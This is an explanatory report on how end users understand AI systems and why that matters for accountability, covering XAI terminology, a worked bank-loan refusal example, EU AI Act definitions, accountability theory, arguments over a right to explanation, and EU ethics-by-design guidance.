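# End Users' Understanding of AI Systems and Its Role in Accountability

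## What is the difference between interpretable to developers and understandable to users?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make AI systems comprehensible to people. People differ in what they know about a system and how much of it they can see. An engineer who built a bank's credit-scoring system may be able to trace how it arrives at a score, while the customer who receives the score cannot. Here, a system is interpretable to the degree that someone with technical skill and access can work out how it produces its outputs, and understandable to the degree that a person without technical training can grasp what it does, why it gave a particular result and how that result affects them.

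The core of such a system is a model, a mathematical function that takes in facts about a case and returns a number. A credit model might take in a person's age and income and return an estimate of the chance that the person will repay. A training program produces this function, so nobody writes it by hand. The program starts from a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and changes them until the outputs fit a large file of past cases, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. The bank then picks a threshold and refuses applicants who score below it.

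Some trained models are easy to read, such as a formula that fits on a page and only multiplies a handful of inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. Deep neural networks, which pass the inputs through many layers of small calculations, are hard to read. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 contributions to the field, describes these networks as having hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. The largest models today have many times more. An engineer can print out every parameter, but *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) explains that the network forms its own internal rules from the data, and the parameters that encode them are close to meaningless to a human reader. Systems can also become opaque when people write the rules themselves, as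 they did for the expert systems of the 1970s, where the rules piled up until users could no longer follow them.

An explanation connects a system's output to something the reader can check or act on, such as the inputs that most influenced the output or a change that would have reversed it. Which connection is useful depends on the reader.

### A refused loan

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which a bank's model decides on loans using only the applicant's age, yearly income and current account balance. The bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old woman with an income of $50,000 a year and $4,000 in her account.

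The developer wants to know whether the model works as intended, and she cares about this one refusal mainly because it may be a sign of a fault. The loan officer who has to relay the decision wants to know whether to rely on it or question it. The applicant may want to know whether the bank had her details right and treated her fairly, and whether earning or saving more would change the answer.

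Suppose the developer now draws a dependence plot, a common tool for inspecting a model. Each dot stands for one person in the data. Its horizontal position shows that person's account balance, and its vertical position shows how much of the score an explanation method attributes to that balance. The plot helps the developer decide where to look next. If two people have almost the same balance but their dots are far apart, the effect of the balance depends on something else.

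The applicant is one dot among hundreds on the plot. If the dots rise from left to right, she will probably conclude that a higher balance would raise her score, but she may be wrong. Günther and colleagues demonstrate this error with a model that predicts heart disease. Their plot for age slopes upward, yet when they increase one patient's age and hold everything else fixed, the predicted risk falls. The plot shows only the part of the prediction credited to age, and the parts credited to other inputs can change as age changes. A specialist in the method knows to allow for this, but a layperson learns nothing from the plot or draws a false conclusion from it.

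### What each person wants to know

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, classified such needs using more than 100 publications that present explanations as a way to meet them. They distinguish five classes of stakeholders. Their "users" are people such as loan officers, judges and doctors, who consider a system's recommendation when making decisions. Users mainly need a system they can work with and a sense of how far to trust it. Those who trust it too little keep intervening in a process that works, while those who trust it too much follow the output when they should challenge it. Developers want to verify the system and improve its performance. "Affected parties", such as loan applicants, care about fairness and whether the decision rests on morally acceptable grounds. The other two classes are deployers, who bring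 a system into an organisation and want staff to accept it and the law to permit it, and regulators, who set the rules.

These needs are plausible but have been tested little. Most of the publications only assert that explanations serve a need. Where a publication did not name the people who have the need, Langer and colleagues assigned it to a class themselves, mostly by common sense, and nobody asked refused applicants what they needed. The causal chain they draw is more useful. A method produces information, the information has to change what a person understands, and only the changed understanding can satisfy the person's need. A bank can therefore send an applicant a correct plot and still not meet the applicant's need, because the plot didn't change what the applicant understands.

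They also distinguish between a system being fair and a person being able to judge whether it is fair. Explanations help people judge. If an explanation reveals that a model penalises applicants for something irrelevant, it has served its purpose, but the model remains as unfair as before until somebody changes it.

Researchers can at least partly measure whether a person understands a model. Langer and colleagues list tasks from earlier experiments, such as asking people to predict what a model would output for a given profile or to say which inputs it uses. These tasks can also identify people who feel sure they understand but do not.

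Explanations differ in scope as well as in audience. A global explanation covers the functioning of the whole model; a local explanation covers one decision. In guidance for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, matches the two to their readers: developers mostly need global explanations, to foresee where the model will misbehave and to correct it, with some local ones for odd cases, while end users need local explanations of individual decisions. (Beaudouin and colleagues treat "local" and "post hoc", meaning computed after the fact, as one and the same. Ward does not, since an after-the-fact method can also approximate the logic of a whole model.)

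This rule of thumb works for the loan. The applicant asked about her own refusal, and a description of the bank's modelling choices would not answer her. It works less well for fairness, the need that Langer and colleagues put first for people in her position. An account of her case alone cannot show whether the bank treated her fairly, because that depends on how the model treats other people, such as applicants with the same finances but a different age. Global explanations also need not be technical. Beaudouin and colleagues include plain overviews, such as Google's public description of how its search ranking works, as well as the release of source code and training data. An applicant could read an overview herself but would need an expert to interpret source code.

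### Words that trade places

The field has no agreed terms for these concepts. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, lists seven terms that are used ambiguously, including "explainability", "interpretability" and "perspicuity".

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues made one of the fuller attempts to distinguish these terms. They call a model understandable if a person can grasp its function without an account of its internal structure or how it processes data, which is close to what the applicant needs. They describe interpretability as a passive characteristic that comes from the model's design, the level at which the model makes sense to an observer. Explainability is active and covers whatever a model does to clarify its workings, including techniques added later to a model that is unreadable by design. The distinction is not entirely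 consistent, since a few lines later they define interpretability as an ability to explain or to provide meaning in understandable terms, which also sounds active. Their emphasis on the audience has lasted better. Their definition of explainable AI begins "Given an audience", so the same model can be explainable to its developer but not to the applicant.

The US standards agency NIST published a rival scheme that uses the terms the opposite way. In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) reserves "explanation" for an accurate description of the mechanism that produced an output, often for someone who wants to improve that mechanism. He uses "interpretation" for the meaning a person finds in an output by relating it to the system's purpose and to their own goals and values. In his example of a car's "check engine" light,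 the explanation is that the car's software detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

This distinction draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store information at several levels of precision at once and prefer to decide using the least precise version that still makes a meaningful difference. Broniatowski applies it to a model that advises a doctor on antibiotics and puts the chance of a bacterial infection at 5 to 10 percent. An explanation would list the model's weights and the patient's symptoms and show how they combine into that figure. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, and could cause side effects and add to resistance. If the theory is right, an understandable account has to relate the number to something the reader cares about. Simplifying the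 technical language or adding detail about the mechanism is not enough.

NIST carried this vocabulary into its main guidance on AI risk, a framework it is now revising. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines explainability as "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability as "why" it did, along with what the decision means to the user. Beaudouin and colleagues note that some machine-learning practitioners use the terms in almost the opposite way. For them, interpretability means showing an expert how the whole system functions, and explainability means explaining a particular decision to an end user. An engineer used to those definitions could answer each of NIST's two requirements with the document meant for the other.

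Beaudouin and colleagues use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, since the dictionary defines interpreting as explaining and data scientists simply prefer one word while policymakers prefer the other. They think the differences in usage matter only as a sign that there is no consensus. That is reasonable for choosing a label, but too loose when someone has to check whether an organisation gave an explanation to the person who needed it, because a word that covers both developers and users makes it easy to serve only one group.

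Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) go further in *What is Interpretability?* and argue that mixing the terms creates a false problem. They hold that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is, so a model does not become less explainable as it grows more complex, although many people assume it does. If an explanation deduces an event from a law and some facts, replacing the law with twenty narrower laws that together imply it leaves the deduction valid but harder to follow. By the same reasoning, the bank could explain the refusal completely by listing every parameter of its model and calculating the score from the applicant's three figures, but she could do nothing with that explanation. On this view, complexity makes explanations harder to understand, and people who call for explainable AI are often asking for explanations they can understand. Interpretation then means turning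 one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

This fits the loan case well, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "explanation". Few refused applicants would agree that they had received one if the bank sent them a million numbers. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, uses a definition closer to ordinary speech. It notes that the terminology is inconsistent, adopts "explainability" as the umbrella term, and defines it as the property that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. This definition also includes the audience, and there is wider agreement on that than on any of the terms.

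The meaning of "transparency" also varies. For Beaudouin and colleagues, it can simply mean releasing information as it stands, whether or not anyone can understand it. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, use a far more demanding definition, the accessibility and understandability of a system's internal mechanisms to people without a technical background. They also criticize the European Union's AI Act for using "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, and argue that the ambiguity creates a liability risk for companies.

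The manifesto proposes, as a minimal remedy, that authors always state what they mean. This report uses "interpretability" for technical readers and "understandability" for lay readers. Explainability is the ability of a system, and of the organisation behind it, to give explanations suited to a given audience. Transparency is the availability of information, whether or not its readers understand it. This usage departs from NIST's and stays close to the way many engineers talk. Beaudouin and colleagues use one word for interpretability and understandability, but this report keeps two because a bank may satisfy its own engineers while giving the applicant no useful explanation, and a single word would hide that difference.

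### Three people called "the user"

"User" can also refer to people in different positions. The loan officer is an operator, who works with the system's output on the bank's behalf. The applicant is an affected person, who may never use the system or even know that it exists. A consumer, such as someone who asks a chatbot which loan to take out, uses a system privately and is affected by the results. All three are end users in the broad sense that they did not build the system, and one person can hold more than one of these positions. Langer and colleagues call only operators "users", and ISO/IEC list the "AI user" and the "AI subject" separately.

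The history of the word "user" in European law still confuses readers. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it placed duties on the "providers" who develop systems and on "users". According to JD Supra's summary, *A proposal for the Regulation of AI offers the first structured approach*, the draft counted as a user anyone who had an AI system under their authority and used it, whether an individual or an organisation, but left out personal, non-professional use. A bank that used AI to assess an applicant was therefore a user, but the applicant was not. Nor was a private person using a chatbot, since the term excluded consumers who used AI for personal reasons, as the law firm Goodwin's *New Horizons* (2021) pointed out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Expert explainer* (2022) called the definition counter-intuitive and observed that the draft had no word for the ultimate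 end user.

In its negotiating position, the European Parliament tried to fix both faults. It renamed users "deployers" and proposed defining "affected persons" as people or groups who are subject to an AI system or otherwise affected by it, according to *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act*, a summary by another law firm, Hunton Andrews Kurth. Only the first change survived in full. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which contains the law's definitions, defines a deployer in almost the same words that the draft had used for a user. It doesn't define an affected person, although the phrase appears in the definition of AI literacy. It does define "operator", but the term covers providers, importers and distributors as well as deployers, and the legislators did not mean it to describe a loan officer acting for a bank.

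The old wording still appears in the literature. In 2025, Teodorescu and colleagues quoted Article 13 of the Act as requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough "to enable users to interpret the system's output". The word in the final text, which Günther and colleagues quote, is "deployers". Article 13 requires the provider of the system to make the output interpretable to the bank, but a reader who sees the older version and takes "users" in its everyday sense will think the system must be interpretable to the applicant.

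### Whether understanding depends on interpretability

A model can be interpretable to its developers without being understandable to its users. Broniatowski describes an algorithm that recommends turning down someone who wants to rent a home. The model is a logistic regression, one of the most readable kinds, which weights each input, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. An analyst with the equation can put in the applicant's figures, see that the probability falls below the threshold, and notice that the length of the rental history contributes most. The applicant, given the same coefficients, would see only a list of decimals. A sentence telling them that they have no record as a tenant and need to build one would help, but someone has to write it. Ward also concedes that a transparent model can serve as its own explanation only for a technical audience. Broniatowski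 cites an experiment in which a transparent model with few inputs did not make people's predictions more accurate, and may have left them less able to correct the model's mistakes, because they had too much information to take in.

Interpretability is therefore not enough for users to understand a system, but it makes the system easier to explain to them. The analyst could read the decisive factor from the equation, which Broniatowski notes is harder with deep neural networks.

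Users can understand a system whose workings they cannot read, as drivers do every day. A driver who sees a warning light knows what it means for her and what to do, even if she has no idea how the software measures fuel flow. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a partly self-driving car. The driver needs to know that the car has not recognised the cyclist ahead, so that she can brake. Engineers investigating a crash need a detailed record of every step in the car's processing. That record would overwhelm the driver, and the engineers could not debug the car from a warning that something is in the road.

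However, the driver's understanding depends on engineers, who connected the light to a real fault and can check that the connection holds. The loan applicant depends on others in the same way, but with less reason for confidence. As Günther and colleagues point out, two very different models can give her the same advice about her account balance. Once she follows it, one model keeps her above the threshold however much more she saves, while the other puts her back below it if she saves a little more or has a birthday. She cannot tell from the advice which model the bank uses.

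The provider has access to the model, so it can find out within what limits the advice holds and tell the applicant. It can do this by changing one input at a time and recording how the output changes, even if nobody can interpret the model. Her understanding therefore requires that someone with access has tested the statements the bank makes to her. This is a weaker condition than interpretability, but she still cannot verify it for herself. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that with some complex models, testing will only reveal that the natural reading of an explanation is false. Plainer wording cannot fix the explanation in that case, and the bank has to tell her this or use a different model.

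## Why does holding someone to account depend on explanation?

The refused applicant has to rely on the bank and the provider to test the model and tell her the truth. Accountability gives them a reason to do so, because somebody can demand an answer from them and they can face consequences if it is a bad one.

### An actor, a forum and a duty to explain

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a paper on European government, traces it to 1085, when William I of England required landholders to render a count of their possessions. Now citizens call the authorities to account instead.

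Bovens defines accountability narrowly so that a researcher can check whether it exists in a given case, although people today also use the word loosely to praise any well-run institution. In his definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or a parliament.

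The exchange usually has three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and, especially after a failure, explains and justifies it. The forum then questions the information or the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and consequences may follow, from a fine to bad publicity. Someone other than the forum may impose them. For example, many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but a parliament that reads their findings can put pressure on a minister. Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions. Bovens includes the possibility of sanctions because without it the actor is only providing information.

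Transparency alone does not meet this definition. If the bank publishes a description of its model, no particular forum has to examine the description, and the bank does not have to answer questions about it.

Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, applied the relation to algorithms in a review of 242 articles published between 2008 and 2018. The review sorted the articles by what they contributed on the actor, the forum, the relationship between the two, the content of the account and the consequences. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, a study of a court case about a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, quotes Wieringa's definition of algorithmic accountability as a relationship "where the topic of explanation and/or justification is an algorithmic system". On this definition the algorithm is the subject of the account,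 but a person or organisation still has to give that account, so a bank cannot answer an applicant by saying that the computer decided.

### What it takes to owe an answer

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, start from the same relation and define its core as answerability, the obligation to inform an authority about one's conduct and justify it. This obligation often counterbalances an earlier delegation, in which a principal entrusted the actor with a task. They name three conditions without which nobody is answerable:

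- **Authority recognition.** Both sides accept that the actor holds the task and must answer for it, and they accept the standards and procedures for doing so. Otherwise the actor reports only as a favour.
- **Interrogation.** Someone outside can scrutinise the actor. A person who answers only to their own conscience may be morally responsible but is not accountable.
- **Limitation of power.** The forum can monitor and evaluate what the actor does with the delegated power, which keeps the actor from using it arbitrarily.

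The loan doesn't fit the first condition well. For simplicity, Novelli and colleagues treat the forum and the principal as the same party, but the applicant never entrusted the bank with judging her creditworthiness. Bovens's version fits better because it allows for forums, such as courts, that delegated nothing to the actors they judge. The bank owes the applicant an answer only if the law or the bank's own rules entitle her to ask for one.

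Any accountability relation has seven features, each of which answers a question. Novelli and colleagues illustrate them with their own example of a bank loan.

| Feature | Question | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What for? | Granting a loan |
| Range | About what? | The algorithm that evaluates creditworthiness |
| Agent | Who? | The bank |
| Forum | To whom? | The customer |
| Standard | According to what? | The rule against discrimination |
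| Process | How? | A request for an explanation |
| Implications | What follows? | Possibly a revised decision |

(For the standard, the table gives the rule that discriminatory data breaks. Their own entry is "discriminatory data", which is the fault the customer complains about.) The answers can change with the agent and the forum. If the provider is the agent and a regulator is the forum, the range may be the choice of training data, the process an audit and the implication a fine. An explanation written for the customer would be of little use to that regulator.

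Novelli and colleagues also distinguish four goals of accountability. Compliance means holding the actor to legal, ethical or technical standards. Report means recording the actor's conduct so that the actor can explain and justify it. Oversight means gathering and evaluating evidence, and enforcement means deciding what consequences the actor must bear. Lawmakers rarely give all four equal weight. Those who want to prevent harm concentrate on compliance and on checks before a system goes into use, an emphasis Novelli and colleagues saw in the draft of the EU AI Act. After harm has occurred, report and enforcement matter more. A bank that passed every check in advance may still have nothing useful to tell the applicant who comes to it after the event.

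Accountability can exist without one of these goals, though in a reduced form. Novelli and colleagues quote a "purely coercive" conception from the business ethicist John Kaler, in which people are accountable if others can punish their misconduct, whether or not they explain anything. A regulator could apply it to banks by counting refusals and fining any bank that turned down too many older applicants. Explanation becomes essential when the outcome alone does not show whether the actor did wrong. A bank could refuse a woman a loan through either a sound process or a faulty one, and only an account of its reasons can show which it used.

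### Information that nobody has to answer for

If people need an explanation to judge a bank's refusal, the bank needs a reason to give a good one. Williams, Cloete and colleagues (2022) argue in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* that accountability provides that reason. They arrange the terms from AI guidelines in a sequence, starting with transparency and then interpretability, which they apply to lay readers as well as experts. Next is explainability, which requires whoever runs the system to select from the available information and give an account to a particular audience. Because the explainer may select too narrowly, reviewability lets other people obtain what they need to assess the system. Williams and colleagues describe this as a move from "push", where the organisation supplies information, to "pull", where others retrieve it.

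Accountability comes after transparency and interpretability. Some argue that it is hard to see how requiring an organisation to be transparent or interpretable could have practical effect unless someone can call it to account for being opaque. This may be too strong, because companies sometimes explain themselves voluntarily to win customers' trust. But they can stop whenever an explanation would embarrass them, which is when customers most need one.

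Accountability also determines what an explanation should contain. Williams and colleagues recommend asking first what the account is for. To win compensation in court, a claimant needs to establish who caused the harm and which legal standard that party breached. If managers want to find out what went wrong, the staff who designed or deployed the system have to describe its purpose, its behaviour and the people involved in terms the managers can follow. A criminal trial may require an account that lay jurors can understand.

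Giving reasons for a decision can help even before anyone disputes it. Williams and colleagues quote an English judge, Stephen Sedley, who observed in 1994 that giving reasons may help the decision-maker focus on the right questions and may alert the recipient to a flaw that a court can examine. They also acknowledge a legal tradition that values fair procedures as a form of respect for the person, even when those procedures do not change the result.

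### Where end users stand

The affected person can be the forum. The applicant asks the bank for its reasons and decides whether she accepts them. She is a weak forum, because she can complain or go to another bank but cannot fine anyone or order a new decision. She has more influence as a claimant before a court, a regulator or an ombudsman. But she must first notice that something may be wrong and describe it well enough for them to take it up.

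The loan officer is among those held to account. An officer who doesn't know what a score is based on can pass it on but cannot justify acting on it. Officers also have a personal stake in understanding the system. Williams and colleagues use researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human who takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An officer who understands the system's limits can show which part of a decision was their own and which part came from the people who built or bought the model.

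The public rarely judges a single loan refusal. It relies on courts, regulators, elected representatives and journalists to examine how banks lend and report what they find. Citizens need to know which rules the banks apply and whether anyone is checking, so that they can object to the rules or to the quality of the checking. They can do this without following the model's calculations.

### The refusal, stage by stage

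Suppose the applicant has $14,000 in her account, but the bank's file shows $4,000 because an employee dropped a digit. The model worked as designed and refused her because of the wrong figure.

The bank first has to inform her and justify its decision. If it writes only that her credit score was insufficient, it repeats the result and gives her nothing to check. A dependence plot would not help her either. If the bank writes that a balance of $4,000 counted heavily against her, she can see the mistake at once. The process can also fail inside the bank, when the officer who writes the letter does not know which inputs the model used.

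She may then ask whether the corrected balance would change the answer and whether her age counted against her. The officer can answer the first question by entering the correct balance and running the model again. The second question needs someone with access to the model and to other applicants' results. An officer who does not realise this may reassure her sincerely but wrongly, and she cannot tell that the reassurance has no basis.

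At the judgement stage, she can decide for herself that the bank used a false figure. Her question about age is one for a regulator, which could compare many applicants if the bank kept the records and the regulator's staff can read them. If the matter reaches a court, the judge may understand the model no better than she does and will depend on experts to explain it. Accountability fails at this stage if the body with the power to judge cannot follow the evidence.

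Imposing consequences takes power as well as understanding. The applicant may understand the error fully and still be unable to make the bank correct it. But a forum that has the power can impose consequences on the wrong party. If nobody traces the refusal to the faulty file, the bank may discipline the officer or retrain a model that was working correctly, and the next applicant whose file is missing a digit will also be refused.

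The user's own understanding matters most at the start, when she is the only person likely to notice that the balance is wrong. Later, she can rely on experts and institutions for much of the understanding, if she has given them a reason to investigate.

### Do organisations owe people explanations?

An explanation is useful to someone who wants to hold a bank to account, but it does not follow that the bank owes her one. Philosophers have defended a duty to explain on at least three grounds, and each focuses on a different person's understanding.

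Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, illustrates what can go wrong for the affected person with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him and so could not have avoided it and cannot contest it. He lacks what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. People use this ability to influence the rules, plan their conduct to satisfy them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Vredenburgh argues that people have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within hierarchical institutions they cannot reasonably avoid. On her account, an interest grounds a right if the protection is necessary and its burdens are tolerable.

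The right covers two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule behind a decision and the main reasons for having or applying it. A causal explanation describes what generally causes the outcome the rule rewards, such as repaying a loan, so people know what to change.

Vredenburgh argues that evidence of wrongdoing is no substitute for explanation, even if it is easier to provide, because most people would not recognise such evidence and have no lawyer in the family to help. She discusses Kyle Behm, whom several employers turned down after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint.

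The more serious difficulty is giving people explanations they can use without overburdening institutions. A simple explanation may omit what matters, a detailed one may be usable only by experts, and tailoring explanations to each person would be a heavy burden. Vredenburgh answers that institutions should give the general rules and that people should have free expert help, like the help caseworkers give welfare claimants. Her best evidence that general rules can be enough comes from Australia, where an automated system looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. It issued false debt notices to people with seasonal or irregular work. Once public campaigns had publicized the method, people could correct mistakes without learning how the system had processed their own file. For high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute entitlements,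 she would rule out systems so opaque that people have no opportunity to understand how to comply.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, object that in most cases an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or worse than other ways of achieving the same good. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, similarly doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people have moral reasons to want. Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. The missing digit is one such case, because a statistical check of the whole model could easily overlook it, while the applicant would spot it immediately. She would only need to see the figure and know that it mattered, and the bank can tell her both with little effort.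 Karlan and Kugelberg's objection therefore has more force against a right to learn a model's inner workings than against this modest version.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) focuses on the public's role in authorising power. Some people use AI systems to shape the lives of others who cannot do the same to them. Lazar argues that even when such power serves good ends, its holders must follow proper procedures and have the right to use it. When they govern others, that right comes from the community's authorisation, and the community cannot authorise what it cannot check. He imagines a town that lets a computer secretly select 100 litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. No constable can prove their authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give them any.

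The powerful must therefore be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to determine whether they are acting legitimately. This takes less technical detail than one might expect. Citizens need to know which rules and evidence a system applies, whether it treats similar cases the same way, and who made the choices behind it. Explaining the system as a whole is often enough, without explaining each decision separately.

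Many people object that accuracy matters more than explanation. A patient would rather have a treatment that works for unknown reasons than a less effective one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that the same reasoning would excuse a wise dictator, whom people would still have good reason to overthrow. He adds that medicine is a special case, because trials can verify a treatment, and patients have grounds to trust doctors whose interests align with their own. Lending decisions are harder to verify, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and applicants have less reason to trust the bank, because its interests differ from theirs.

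Lazar's argument is stronger for governments than for private banks, because customers do not authorise a bank in the way that voters authorise a government. He thinks the standards still apply with some force wherever the stakes are comparable and someone uses power to govern. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) is more sceptical, arguing that philosophical theories of state legitimacy are poorly suited to establishing when automated decision systems are legitimate. One bank's refusal is probably too minor for Lazar's argument to apply, but a scoring system shared by most lenders might not be.

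Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that a decision-maker can wrong someone by how they handle the case. In their view, people who make decisions about others owe them due consideration, which involves duties about evidence and how to act on it. Using an automated system sometimes violates these duties, and this counts heavily against opaque systems. Their discussion of evidence covers accuracy, the neglect of available evidence, and evidence that it would be morally wrong to use.

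*Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) gives an example of neglected evidence. A loan applicant may be a student, which could bear on the decision, but a model whose only inputs are age, income and balance cannot take that into account. The duty to consider such evidence falls on the bank, so the bank has to understand the model well enough to know what it leaves out, even if the applicant never asks for an explanation.

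Critics see a double standard here, since human decisions are opaque as well. A loan officer may be biased without knowing it and invent respectable reasons afterwards. Lazar answers that institutions can explain human decisions without knowing what the officials were thinking, by showing what procedure they followed and what evidence they used. Institutions can, he argues, explain automated decisions the same way. Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that a difference remains, because people who give a reason for a decision often hold themselves to it afterwards. An officer who tells one applicant that her savings decided the matter is under some pressure to treat the next applicant's savings the same way. Software that generates an explanation puts no such pressure on the model, so the stated reason constrains future decisions only if someone at the bank adopts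 it and makes sure the model follows it.

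## Why does ethics-by-design guidance require explainability?

A bank can accurately explain its model's decisions only if someone has kept the records and built the tools that show how the model reached them. Engineers have to plan for this early, because if a loan system doesn't store the figures behind each refusal, nobody can recover them when an applicant asks a year later.

Ethics by design is a method for settling such matters during development. Developers turn ethical principles into requirements that the system has to meet, just as it has to meet requirements for speed or security. AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024), a report from a European AI ethics initiative, describes it as bringing ethical and moral principles into the design, development and monitoring of a system. It resembles privacy by design, the older practice of building data protection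 into software from the start.

Explainability suits ethics by design because AI systems don't have it automatically. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft technical standard, point out that engineers have to design transparency in, which can be very difficult with neural networks. They want transparency because somebody has to find out why systems go wrong, because users need to understand them, and because accountability is impossible without it. They cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, more than any other principle. However, they complain that each set has its own vague definition of it. Developers cannot build to a vague definition, so a lot depends on how the principle is turned into a specification.

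### From a principle to a checklist

In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel the European Commission had set up the year before, published guidelines for trustworthy AI. One of the guidelines' ethical principles is explicability, which means that people should be able to find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it made a decision. The group also set seven requirements, which the Commission summarises on its page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019).

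Explicability reappears mainly in the requirement of transparency, which has three parts. Traceability means keeping records of the data and processes that led to a decision. Explainability covers both the technical process and the reasoning behind a particular decision, and the explanation has to suit the person receiving it. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. Accountability is a separate requirement that covers responsibility, audits and redress for people the system has harmed.

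The group turned these requirements into self-assessment questions in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), after a pilot that included 50 in-depth interviews with companies. The group demands explanations mainly so that people can challenge decisions that affect them, directly or indirectly. These people must, as far as possible, receive an explanation and understand it. The group accepts that developers cannot always explain why a model produced a given output. For such "black boxes", they may have to rely on traceability, audits and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explanation people need depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

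After this introduction, the group asks only two questions on explainability: whether the organisation explained the system's decisions to users, and whether it continuously surveys users about their understanding of those decisions. Both questions are narrower than the reason given for them because they mention only users. Elsewhere in the list, the group often names "subjects", the people a decision affects, alongside end users. A bank could therefore answer yes to both questions after explaining the scores to its loan officers and surveying them, even if it told the refused applicant nothing. A survey is also a weak check because people can feel sure that they understand a model when they don't.

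The group's accountability questions have a similar gap. They cover whether independent third parties can audit the system, whether subjects and others can report problems, and whether the organisation has built in ways to obtain redress, but none addresses whether a refused applicant would learn enough to use any of these.

Software engineers have also adopted this principle in practice. SE-ML's *Explain Results and Decisions to Users*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices for machine learning, draws on the EU guidelines and gives two reasons for following them. Users may accept a decision more readily if they understand its basis, and they can raise concerns if the explanation is unsatisfactory. These reasons can conflict. A bank that mainly wants applicants to accept its decisions has a motive to send a reassuring letter, even when an applicant who may have grounds for complaint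 needs one that shows the decision's weak points.

### The 2021 guidance, step by step

*Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) is the fullest European attempt to turn these principles into engineering work. Dainow and Brey wrote it for researchers who develop or use AI with money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and built on the expert group's guidelines and two EU-funded projects, SHERPA and SIENNA.

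Dainow and Brey start from six principles: respect for human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability and oversight. The expert group had put human oversight with human agency, but Dainow and Brey move it to accountability because, they argue, people can only take responsibility for a system they understand and control.

The principles form the top of a model with five layers, each more specific than the one above. For the loan system, the descent might go like this:

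1. **Principle.** Stakeholders can know and understand the system's purpose, inputs and operations.
2. **Ethical requirement.** The system's decisions are explainable to users, where possible with the reasons for them.
3. **Guideline.** While designing the system, the developers plan how the bank will explain a refusal.
4. **Methodology.** The team finds the right place for that task in its own way of working, such as Agile, in which developers build software in short repeated cycles.
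5. **Tools and methods.** The team picks something to do the job, such as explanation software or a model card, a short standard document that describes a model.

The approach gives engineers concrete tasks because most of them have no training in ethical analysis. Dainow and Brey spread 63 numbered tasks over six phases of development, which a team can repeat or reorder to fit its own methodology. Two thirds of the tasks fall in the two design phases. The ones that bear on explanation run through the whole process:

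| Phase | What developers do about explanation |
|---|---|
| Specification of objectives | Judge whether the system's purpose leaves room for the transparency it will need, and consult the people it will affect |
| Specification of requirements | Check whether the planned techniques allow enough transparency, which some deep learning techniques may not |
| High-level design | Plan how to explain decisions, make the system log them, and prepare documents in layers, from plain overviews to technical detail |
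| Data collection and preparation | Record how they corrected biased data and, where possible, keep track of which training data the system used |
| Detailed design and development | Find out how far people can understand the outputs, use explanation tools, and justify any operation that nobody can trace |
| Testing and evaluation | Test whether end users understand the system's behaviour, and whether affected persons understand its purpose and limits |

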